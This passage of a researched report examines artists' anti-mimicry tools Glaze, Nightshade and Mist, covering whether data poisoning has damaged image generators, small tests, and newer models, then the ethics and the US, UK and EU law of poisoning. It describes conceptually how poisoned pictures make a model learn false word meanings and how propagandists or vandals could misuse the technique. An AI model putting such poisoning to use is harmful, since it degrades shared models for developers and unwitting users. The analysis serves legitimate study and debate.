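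Researchers have looked for a deeper version of this control. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied the effects of editing a finished model to erase a style, comparing more than 70 artists' styles with similar numbers of objects and celebrities. The most important of the 16 components they examined accounted for an average of 72% of the effect for a celebrity, but only 21% for a style. Erasing a style therefore means changing much more of the model. A slightly larger share of the accidental damage also fell on unrelated subjects than when they erased an object. They suggest suppressing the style only while the model is answering a prompt for it. That would help an artist whose name is popular in prompts, but the company would still have trained on her work.

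Developers' known changes have explanations other than poisoning, mainly picture quality and the risk of lawsuits. Along with the legal risk, poisoning may have given companies a reason to license data rather than scrape it. No developer appears to have said publicly that Nightshade influenced that choice.

### Whether any model has been damaged

There seems to be no confirmed case of Nightshade damaging a commercial image generator. OECD's *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed the practice as a hazard because the press report behind it described possible harm but no actual harm. The entry dates from December 2023, a month before artists could download the program, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

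Shan told Keegan that it was unclear what companies were doing about poisoning because they said so little about it. Their silence doesn't show whether poisoning has damaged their models, because a company would have reasons to keep quiet either way. Admitting damage would encourage more poisoning, and the company might have to explain in court where its pictures came from. If it said instead that Nightshade had failed, it would invite a stronger version.

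The released models are more informative. If a popular generator drew a cow whenever someone asked for a car, users would notice within hours and post the pictures. The lack of such reports is good evidence that nobody has poisoned a common word in a widely used model. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has poisoned rare words, such as the name of a minor illustration style, because users could blame poor results on a lack of training data.

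A company could also have found damage before release without the public ever hearing of it. A developer who noticed that an update had spoiled the model's images of dragons could go back to an earlier copy and remove the new pictures from the training data. That would have cost the company money, which is what the Chicago team wanted, but there is no evidence that it has happened.

### Small tests with the released programs

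People outside the big companies can fine-tune an open model on treated pictures, though they can't retrain DALL-E. Some hobbyists have reported online that SDXL still learned artists' styles from glazed work. These reports rarely include the pictures or settings, so it is hard to know how much protection remained.

Januseva and Zarina ran their study with much the same equipment a hobbyist would use, a free online processor and a training script that a GitHub user had adapted. They took 20 digital portraits by Januseva that had never been online, treated copies with Glaze, Nightshade and Mist, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set. 71 people, 45 of them artists, rated how closely the imitations resembled her work and said whether they would accept each tool's visible changes in return for its protection.

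| Treatment | Similarity of imitations to the originals | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | |
| Glaze, default | 51% | 38% |
| Glaze, high | 28% | 61% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 45% |
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 43% | 48% |
| Mist, low | 33% | 76% |
| Mist, default | 17% | 79% |
| Mist, high | 9% | 49% |

Glaze made little difference at its default setting, and most of those who rejected it thought the protection was too weak, not that the marks were too visible. Mist scored well, which shows that the test could detect a strong effect. Mist makes a model reproduce a chaotic pattern, which is easier to notice than a change of style. Januseva and Zarina did not try to remove any of the protections first, and other researchers have shown that noisy upscaling works against Mist.

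The results come from one artist, whose stylised portraits are the kind of smooth digital work that Glaze protects least. Imitations of the untreated portraits got only 58%, so the fine-tuning itself could have been better. On a computer without a suitable graphics card, glazing took two to three hours per picture.

Nightshade didn't cause the models to learn a wrong meaning for any word. The program had tagged the portraits as "character", and that word was in every training caption and every test prompt, yet the models still drew people. Januseva and Zarina think this happened because their experiment differed from the one by Nightshade's developers. Their 20 samples were fewer than the 50 in the developers' smallest successful test, and "character" is a vaguer word than "dog". But every picture in their training set was poisoned, a much higher share than in the developers' tests, so the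 result is still some evidence that Nightshade can fail.

### Newer generators

No published study appears to have tested how the released versions of Glaze or Nightshade affect the training of a generator from 2025 or 2026. Studies of newer protections often use old models too. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) calculates its perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, and tests whether they also work on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

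Glaze's code is private, which makes it harder for outsiders to test. For *StyleGuard* (2025), the researchers gave every other method the same limit on how much any pixel could change. They couldn't set that limit in Glaze, which measures visibility with LPIPS instead, so they wrote their own version from the 2023 paper. Artists can't infer from results for such a copy how version 2.2 would do. Companies also keep their newest generators private, so outsiders can't train them on treated pictures.

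Newer models differ from older ones in ways that should affect how well Glaze and Nightshade work. Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL remove noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture's features and enlarges them again. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers, the design behind language models, and different image encoders. Glaze and Nightshade calculate their changes for a particular encoder, so the changes may not work as intended on a new one.

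Tests of other protections suggest that perturbations made for older models still have some effect on newer ones. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) describes a method that protects photographs of faces, with perturbations calculated on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The strongest perturbations tested reduced the measured likeness between real and generated faces from 0.498 to zero. On FLUX the likeness was still 0.375, though this was lower than with any competing method. The researchers acknowledge that the protection was weaker on the newer models and suggest the change of architecture as a cause.

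The new designs are still vulnerable to perturbations made specifically for them. *BlurGuard* calculated protection against editing separately for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and its method beat the older ones on nearly every measure. Wu and colleagues also found that FLUX learns from wrong captions as readily as SDXL does. The Chicago team could therefore probably adapt its programs to any generator whose encoder is public. For a closed generator, it would have to hope that a perturbation made for another model also worked. Either way, pictures that artists have already posted would keep the old perturbation.

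### Copying a style without training

Glaze was built to disrupt fine-tuning, but many people no longer need to fine-tune a model to imitate a style. When OpenAI added a better image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, users could get pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli just by asking, and ChatGPT's average weekly users passed 150 million for the first time. The model could already imitate the style, and the Glaze Project tells artists that Glaze does little or nothing in that case.

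A model may not know a less famous artist's style, but a user can upload one of her paintings and ask for a lighthouse in the same style. The generator encodes the painting and uses its features alongside the words as the prompt. Nightshade has no effect here because the model isn't training on the painting. Glaze could still help if its cloak misled the encoder. In the 2025 tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* found that Glaze did not hinder edits of a protected picture. There seems to be no equivalent test of the generators people use now, but GPT-4o's success at removing other protections suggests Glaze may not work on them either.

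Reference pictures also make mimicry easier. The mimic needs one good picture instead of 20, and most artists have unglazed work online. If a glazed picture gives a strange result, the mimic can see that within seconds and try another.

People still use fine-tuned models, so Glaze still has a purpose. Januseva and Zarina found one on the sharing site CivitAI that imitates the comic artist Evan Stanley. Users had generated more than 62,000 pictures with it. Its maker said that commissions were too expensive and that he wanted to give people a free alternative.

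Protecting pictures from being used as references may require the developer's help. *GuardDoor* (2025) proposes that the developer train the image encoder to recognise a protective mark and treat any picture that carries it as, for example, a solid black image. An artist would add the mark before posting, and an editing tool would have nothing in her picture to copy. The encoder would still process unmarked pictures normally. The scheme depends on the developer agreeing to adopt it. Users of a closed service could not avoid it, but people who run an open model at home could keep using an older encoder that ignores the mark.

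## Whether poisoning in self-defence is legitimate

An artist who uses Glaze or Nightshade changes her own picture before posting it on the web. The change affects a model only if someone copies the picture and trains the model on it. Defenders of the tools therefore blame any damage on whoever copied the picture. Critics object that a damaged model also works worse for people who never copied anything.

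### The artists' argument

Shan and colleagues base their defence of Nightshade on unequal power. Lawsuits and legislation move slowly, and in the meantime an artist has only opt-outs she can't enforce or check. Zhao gave the painter Kelly McKernan as an example of the harm this can do on Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast. Midjourney suggested her name to users as a style to try, and by his account her income fell so far within a year that she struggled to pay rent. Her case alone can't show how much of that fall the generator caused.

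Zhao also said that many small websites sign poor licensing deals because they expect AI companies to train on their content anyway, leaving them with nothing. Poison is meant to make training without a licence risky, so that artists and websites can ask for better terms. Heather Zheng, who leads the laboratory with him, described Nightshade as collective protection for copyright. "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine," she said.

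The bargaining argument is older than image generators. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and colleagues at Northwestern University to treat the public's data as a bargaining chip. People could withhold or delete their data, which is called a data strike, or poison it by supplying meaningless or harmful data.

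A strike, in which artists withhold their work, would achieve little because companies already hold billions of older pictures and an artist who takes her work down loses clients. That is a reason to spoil the data instead, but sabotage affects customers differently from a strike. Customers of a bakery on strike know to go elsewhere, whereas customers of a sabotaged bakery may unknowingly buy bad bread.

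One of the journalists in Scientific American's *Inside the Race to Protect Artists from Artificial Intelligence* accepts the term "self-defense" for the tools but adds that they are "also a little bit of offense". People generally accept self-defence when it is necessary, proportionate to the threat and directed at the attacker. Poisoning is reasonably proportionate, because a wrong picture is a small harm compared with a lost livelihood. Its necessity is more doubtful, since the biggest companies' training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. However, many artists can't edit that file, and it doesn't protect copies of their work on other sites. Nightshade has the most difficulty meeting the third condition, that the harm should fall on the attacker.

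### Spoiling a copy and spoiling a model

Glaze meets that condition fairly well. It affects only a mimic who fine-tunes a model on one artist's work and anyone who uses that model to imitate her style. A publisher with permission to train on her work can ask her for the untreated files.

An artist may refuse to help others imitate her style even if she has no right to forbid imitation. She may post only a small or watermarked copy of a painting, and she doesn't owe anyone clean training data. Critics can say that copyright generally doesn't protect a style and that art students copy other people's styles all the time, but those points only concern whether she can forbid imitation.

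Nightshade needs a stronger defence because it hurts a company through its users, by making the model serve them badly. Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy, it can be acceptable to cause a harm as a side effect but wrong to cause the same harm as a means to an end. The users' bad pictures are hard to class as a side effect, because the company would be under little pressure if the released model still worked for users.

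A defender of Nightshade can reply that it is mainly a threat. If the threat works, companies buy licences and no user who asks for a car gets a picture of a cow. A company might also discover the damage in testing, in which case only the company is harmed. But artists have to carry out this threat in advance. The poison is already in the pictures when a company decides whether to license them, and the artist can't remove it from copies that other people have made.

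Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, compares data poisoning to the make-up patterns that artists designed to stop surveillance cameras from identifying people, and sees poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. The comparison suits Glaze better than Nightshade, because the make-up hides only its wearer from the camera, while Nightshade is designed to make a model fail for everyone who types the poisoned word.

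*Data poisoning anti-AI theft tools emerge* reports that Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, thinks whether poisoning is ethical depends on where people aim it. Artists can't aim Nightshade precisely because they don't know who will collect their pictures. Spawning, which runs an opt-out registry, has worked on a more selective tool called Kudurru. Communications of the ACM reports that Kudurru acts when a program tries to download an image from a protected site, so it can respond to that downloader alone. It can't protect copies on other sites, which are a large part of the artists' problem.

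### Whether the harm falls only on those who ignore consent

Zheng's assurance that ethical developers are safe depends on what counts as consent. She is right almost by definition if developers need the artist's explicit permission, because everyone who trains on scraped pictures has then ignored consent. But if developers only have to respect a refusal, she is wrong, because many artists can't use robots.txt and a crawler that obeys every opt-out can still collect their treated pictures. The Nightshade team also advises artists not to label treated pictures, so a careful developer has no simple way to avoid them.

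Several people may handle a dataset or a model between the artist and the person who finally gets a bad picture.

| Person | What they do | What the poison does to them |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset curator | Downloads pictures to check their captions, then publishes a list of links | The list leads to poisoned files |
| Base model developer | Downloads the pictures and trains on them | The model learns false meanings for some words |
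| Company that adapts the model | Trains it further on pictures of its own | The adapted model may keep the false meanings |
| User | Types a prompt | The picture is wrong |

The curator and the developer both copied the artist's picture, but the company in the third row may not have. Shan and colleagues name NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI as businesses that take public models and train them further. A company could do this entirely with licensed pictures and its model could still respond wrongly to a poisoned word, since Nightshade's effect survived further training on clean data in the team's tests. Defenders of poisoning can say that the company chose to build on a model made from other people's art, but this is a much weaker accusation than taking the art. A user who only typed a prompt is even further removed from the copying.

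Lawyers who advise businesses on buying AI systems also worry about problems inherited from earlier stages. According to Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, the greatest vulnerability in most real deployments is in the data supply rather than in the safeguards around the finished model.

Academic researchers are a harder case, because many of them do copy artists' pictures. If an artist replaces a file listed in LAION-5B with a treated one, the next person or company to download it might be a doctoral student repeating an experiment or a start-up that wants to sell an image generator. Neither has asked her permission, but the student isn't competing with her for commissions, and in the European Union the law may expressly allow the student to make the copy.

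A standard machine-readable label for poisoned pictures would make Zheng's assurance nearly true, because anyone who trained on a labelled picture would have ignored a warning. But the poison puts pressure on companies only if it stays hidden, and hidden poison harms careful developers as well as careless ones.

### Users and small developers

Defenders of poisoning can argue that a company is responsible for what it sells, but this doesn't remove the poisoner's responsibility. If a restaurant serves mushrooms that its cook took from someone's garden without asking, a diner who gets sick will blame the restaurant. The diner will also blame the gardener if she poisoned the mushrooms to drive customers away from any restaurant that took them.

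Three researchers at Monash University argue in Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) that poisoning could also add to the harms it is meant to resist, because people trust AI systems too much and may keep relying on one after it becomes inaccurate. This is more serious for a chatbot that gives medical advice than for an image generator, because anyone can see when a picture shows a cow instead of a car. But a child who asks for a picture of an unfamiliar bird can't tell if it shows the wrong one. Nightshade should also work best on uncommon words, where users are least likely to spot a mistake.

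Poisoning may also harm small and open developers more than the companies artists are angriest with. A large company can train on pictures it collected before 2024, pay engineers to build a filter and afford a failed update. A university group that downloads 100,000 pictures for an update works in conditions much closer to those in which Nightshade succeeded in the laboratory. The poison is also most likely to work on open models, because their encoders are public.

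The Chicago team replies that small companies are also the least likely to respect an opt-out, since nobody is watching them. Most mimics also use open models, so an artist has no reason to spare a developer just for being small. But poison affects a small company that obeys opt-outs in the same way as one that ignores them.

If licensing became the only safe way to get pictures, the richest companies would have an advantage. Even a fee of one cent per picture would make a large training set too expensive for most universities, though OpenAI could easily pay it. Artists could reply that nobody expects paint manufacturers to give their products away so that poor painters can compete. They could also offer free licences for research, which would help universities but not OpenAI.

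### Vandals, propagandists and shared data

Nightshade's published method works for any pair of words, so the technique that lets an artist make "car" produce a cow could also let a propagandist make the name of a religious group produce pictures of riots. The released app makes this harder because it is meant to apply the same change for everyone who uses a given tag, but anyone able to rebuild the program from the paper would not have that limit.

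In October 2023 Zhao acknowledged that some people might misuse the tool, but said they would struggle to do real damage to large models trained on billions of samples, according to The Blaze's *Data poisoning tool allows artists to corrupt AI models*. The same article quotes Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who expected companies to "think twice" because they could lose an entire model. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if vandals can't do serious damage, artists probably can't either, and companies have little to fear. Artists outnumber vandals, but a propagandist can generate thousands of pictures by machine and post them from fake accounts.

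A better reply is that Nightshade gave propagandists little they didn't already have. They can use the cruder attack of posting pictures with false captions, and they can buy expired web domains whose images are listed in public datasets. Nightshade would still help them get past filters that check whether captions match images, so it does add a small risk.

Critics also fear that the tools make it seem normal to corrupt data that other people use. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the people behind Poison Fountain, the service that supplies faulty text and code to crawlers, want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Unlike artists, they have no work to protect or license. Governments may also adopt the idea. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describes data corruption as a possible military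 strategy that could also profoundly affect how civilians use data.

Neither development shows that artists' tools changed anyone's behaviour. Armies have always tried to deceive each other, and the people behind Poison Fountain say they are motivated by fear of machine intelligence. Artists can also argue that companies broke the earlier norm first, by treating everything on the web as free material.

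Someone can accept an artist's right to alter her own painting without accepting the vandalism of shared resources, and that distinction would limit the spread of the practice. The Monash researchers count editing Wikipedia among the ways an ordinary person can poison data. Putting false statements into an encyclopedia deceives its readers and spoils the work of thousands of volunteers. A picture of a dragon altered with Nightshade still looks like a dragon to people, and its alt text is still correct for blind people using screen readers.

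The Monash researchers, citing the philosopher John Rawls, suggest that poisoning could count as civil disobedience if it resists serious injustice. Rawls meant people who break a law openly and accept the legal consequences in order to change law or policy. Artists who follow the advice not to label their pictures don't act openly, and they may not be breaking any law. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, agrees that people can often manipulate models, but finds it hard to see such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. His doubt is somewhat persuasive when a single artist treats a few pictures, because no company is likely to notice.

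### Computer misuse and civil liability

No court in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to have ruled on a case involving Glaze or Nightshade. Bick (2024), a lawyer, calls AI poisoning a "novel legal self-help technique". The Monash researchers think poisoning might be a crime under US or UK computer misuse laws, and say the legal position of individual users is unclear.

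The most relevant US provision, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Almost any computer connected to the internet is "protected". The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Poisoning that makes a model draw a cow when prompted for a car could fit that definition.

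A prosecutor would have more trouble with the other elements. An artist who posts a picture on her own website doesn't send it to OpenAI. A crawler requests it, and someone later decides to train on it. She could deny intending any damage and say she hoped companies would leave her work alone. Advice to hide the treatment would weaken that defence, as would a post celebrating that she had broken a model.

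Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in one respect, because it covers anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about impairing a program or the reliability of data, as well as anyone who intends to. A prosecutor might therefore not have to prove that the artist wanted the model to fail. The artist would still have to know that her act was unauthorised, and it isn't obvious that she needs anyone's authority to change her own picture on her own computer.

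The nearest precedent is an English case about email, *DPP v Lennon* (2006), in which a teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The High Court held that a company which accepts email doesn't consent to messages meant to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that a company whose crawler collects pictures doesn't consent to sabotaged ones either. But Lennon chose his target and sent it the emails, whereas an artist only posts a picture that any company's crawler might collect.

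An artist's position is weaker if she uploads a poisoned picture to a platform that trains on its users' posts. On Instagram, for example, she sends the file to Meta's computers under terms that allow training. The Monash researchers think that interfering with a model would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. The platform could close her account without going to court. It could also argue more convincingly than an outside scraper that she had damaged its system without authorisation.

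A company could also sue for damages. The US Act allows civil claims, usually if the loss within one year is at least $5,000, and a failed training run would easily exceed that. Proving who caused the loss would be harder. If 5,000 artists had each supplied one treated picture of a dragon, no single picture would have made a measurable difference to the model. The company would also have to disclose in court which pictures it had trained on, and the artists might respond with copyright claims.

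Section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an article believing it is likely to be used to commit a computer misuse offence. This could apply to the Chicago team as the tool's supplier, but only if posting a treated picture is itself an offence, which no court has decided.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as certain medical and hiring tools, to take appropriate measures against data poisoning. Image generators are not normally in that category. The Act gives these developers some responsibility for managing the risk of poisoning, but it does not make poisoning lawful.

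### Removing a cloak as circumvention

US law might also restrict the people who remove the protection. Section 1201(a)(1)(A) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Website owners increasingly rely on it against scrapers, because evasion of a barrier may be easier to prove than copyright infringement. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, explain that courts disagree on whether such a claim can stand alone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allows it, and the Federal Circuit does not.

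In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt. MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025) quotes his comparison of the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Under the statute, a measure controls access if reaching the work requires applying information, a process or a treatment with the owner's authority. A crawler can ignore robots.txt and read the page without doing any of this. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, also refused to let Ziff Davis add more allegations about how the industry treats the file.

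By the same reasoning, a Glaze cloak probably doesn't control access. Anyone can open the picture and see the whole painting without a password or a special program. An artist could argue that the cloak controls a model's access to her style and that noisy upscaling is a "treatment" that defeats it. But the statute covers measures that the owner can authorise people to get past, and there is no authorised way to turn a cloaked picture back into the original.

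Section 1201(b) is a separate rule about measures that protect one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies. It forbids supplying tools to defeat such measures, but not defeating them. It probably doesn't cover someone who sells a program for removing cloaks, because Glaze doesn't stop anyone from copying the picture, and imitating a style isn't normally one of the acts that copyright reserves to the artist. The choice between the two rules is already an issue in a suit by YouTube creators over videos scraped for AI training. Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* reports Apple's argument that the creators are suing under the wrong part of the law.

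Other recent rulings suggest that US judges are reluctant to read the DMCA broadly. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's circumvention suit against SerpAPI, which scrapes Google's search results, though Techdirt notes that Google may file again. Mullin (2026) reports in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that in September the Ninth Circuit rejected a broad reading of section 1202, which protects information attached to a work, such as the author's name. Removing a cloak wouldn't normally delete such information anyway.

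An artist might have a stronger case in Europe. The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects technological measures that restrict acts the rightholder hasn't authorised, and its examples of a protection process include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work". UK law uses almost the same words. A cloak plainly transforms the work. But under the directive a measure is effective only if it "achieves the protection objective", and the artist would have to persuade a court that preventing imitation of a style is an objective copyright recognises. No court appears to have considered the point.

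### Reserving rights in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone do this for any purpose unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right. For material on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an appropriate way to make the reservation. Article 3 separately lets research organisations and cultural institutions do this for scientific research, even if the rightholder has made a reservation. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations.

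Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that UK developers who put general-purpose models on the EU market must in practice follow these rules too.

The Hamburg courts have applied the directive to LAION, the non-profit organisation that made LAION-5B. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to compare it with its description. In September 2024 the regional court ruled that the exception for scientific research covered the copy. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and ruled that a ban written in ordinary language on the picture agency's website did not count as a machine-readable reservation. The case concerned making a dataset, not training a generator on it.

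A perturbation is unlikely to count as a reservation of rights, because it is designed not to look like a message. An artist who treats her picture but adds no reservation has probably left it open to lawful mining in the EU. A developer could then follow the directive exactly and still damage its model by training on the picture. In that case, Zheng's assurance about ethical use would be false even if ethical use meant only lawful use.

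An artist in the EU therefore has good reason to reserve her rights properly, whether or not she uses the tools. Doing so gives her a legal claim against a commercial developer who ignores the reservation, though she may still be unable to prove that a company used her picture. It also puts anyone whose model she then damages in a much worse moral position.

### What the rulings on training mean for unauthorised use

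Artists and the Chicago team often call the training "unauthorised". Nobody disputes that most artists never gave permission, but US law is still unsettled on whether developers needed it. A court may excuse copying as fair use after weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit issued what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first US appellate ruling on fair use and AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to build a competing search tool. The court held that this infringed copyright. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, treats the ruling as a warning to companies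 such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

The judges stressed that they were not deciding a case about generative AI, but lawyers expect other courts to test their reasoning in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Two district judges in California had already ruled on language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful because a model's output could flood the market for the originals.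 Illustrators who compete with generated pictures could make that argument at least as easily as novelists.

UK copyright law has an exception for data mining in non-commercial research but no general one for commercial data mining, so a company that copied art in Britain to train a commercial model would normally need a licence. But many companies train elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its main copyright claim over the training of Stable Diffusion in June 2025, largely because it was hard to show that the copying had happened in the UK, according to Travers Smith's *AI, data and cybersecurity*. That November the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, ruling that the finished model doesn't store copies of the pictures. Getty asked the Court of Appeal to reverse that decision a year later, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

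A dispute over a model's output can also end differently from one over its training. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court.

Artists don't need to win these cases to have a moral complaint, because a company can treat people unfairly without breaking the law. But self-help is easier to justify if the company is breaking the law and the artist can't get a court to stop it in time. This favours Nightshade over Glaze, because Nightshade responds to the copying of actual pictures, which a court may yet decide was unlawful, while Glaze protects a style, which copyright generally doesn't. However, Nightshade could harm many bystanders, and Glaze harms almost none.
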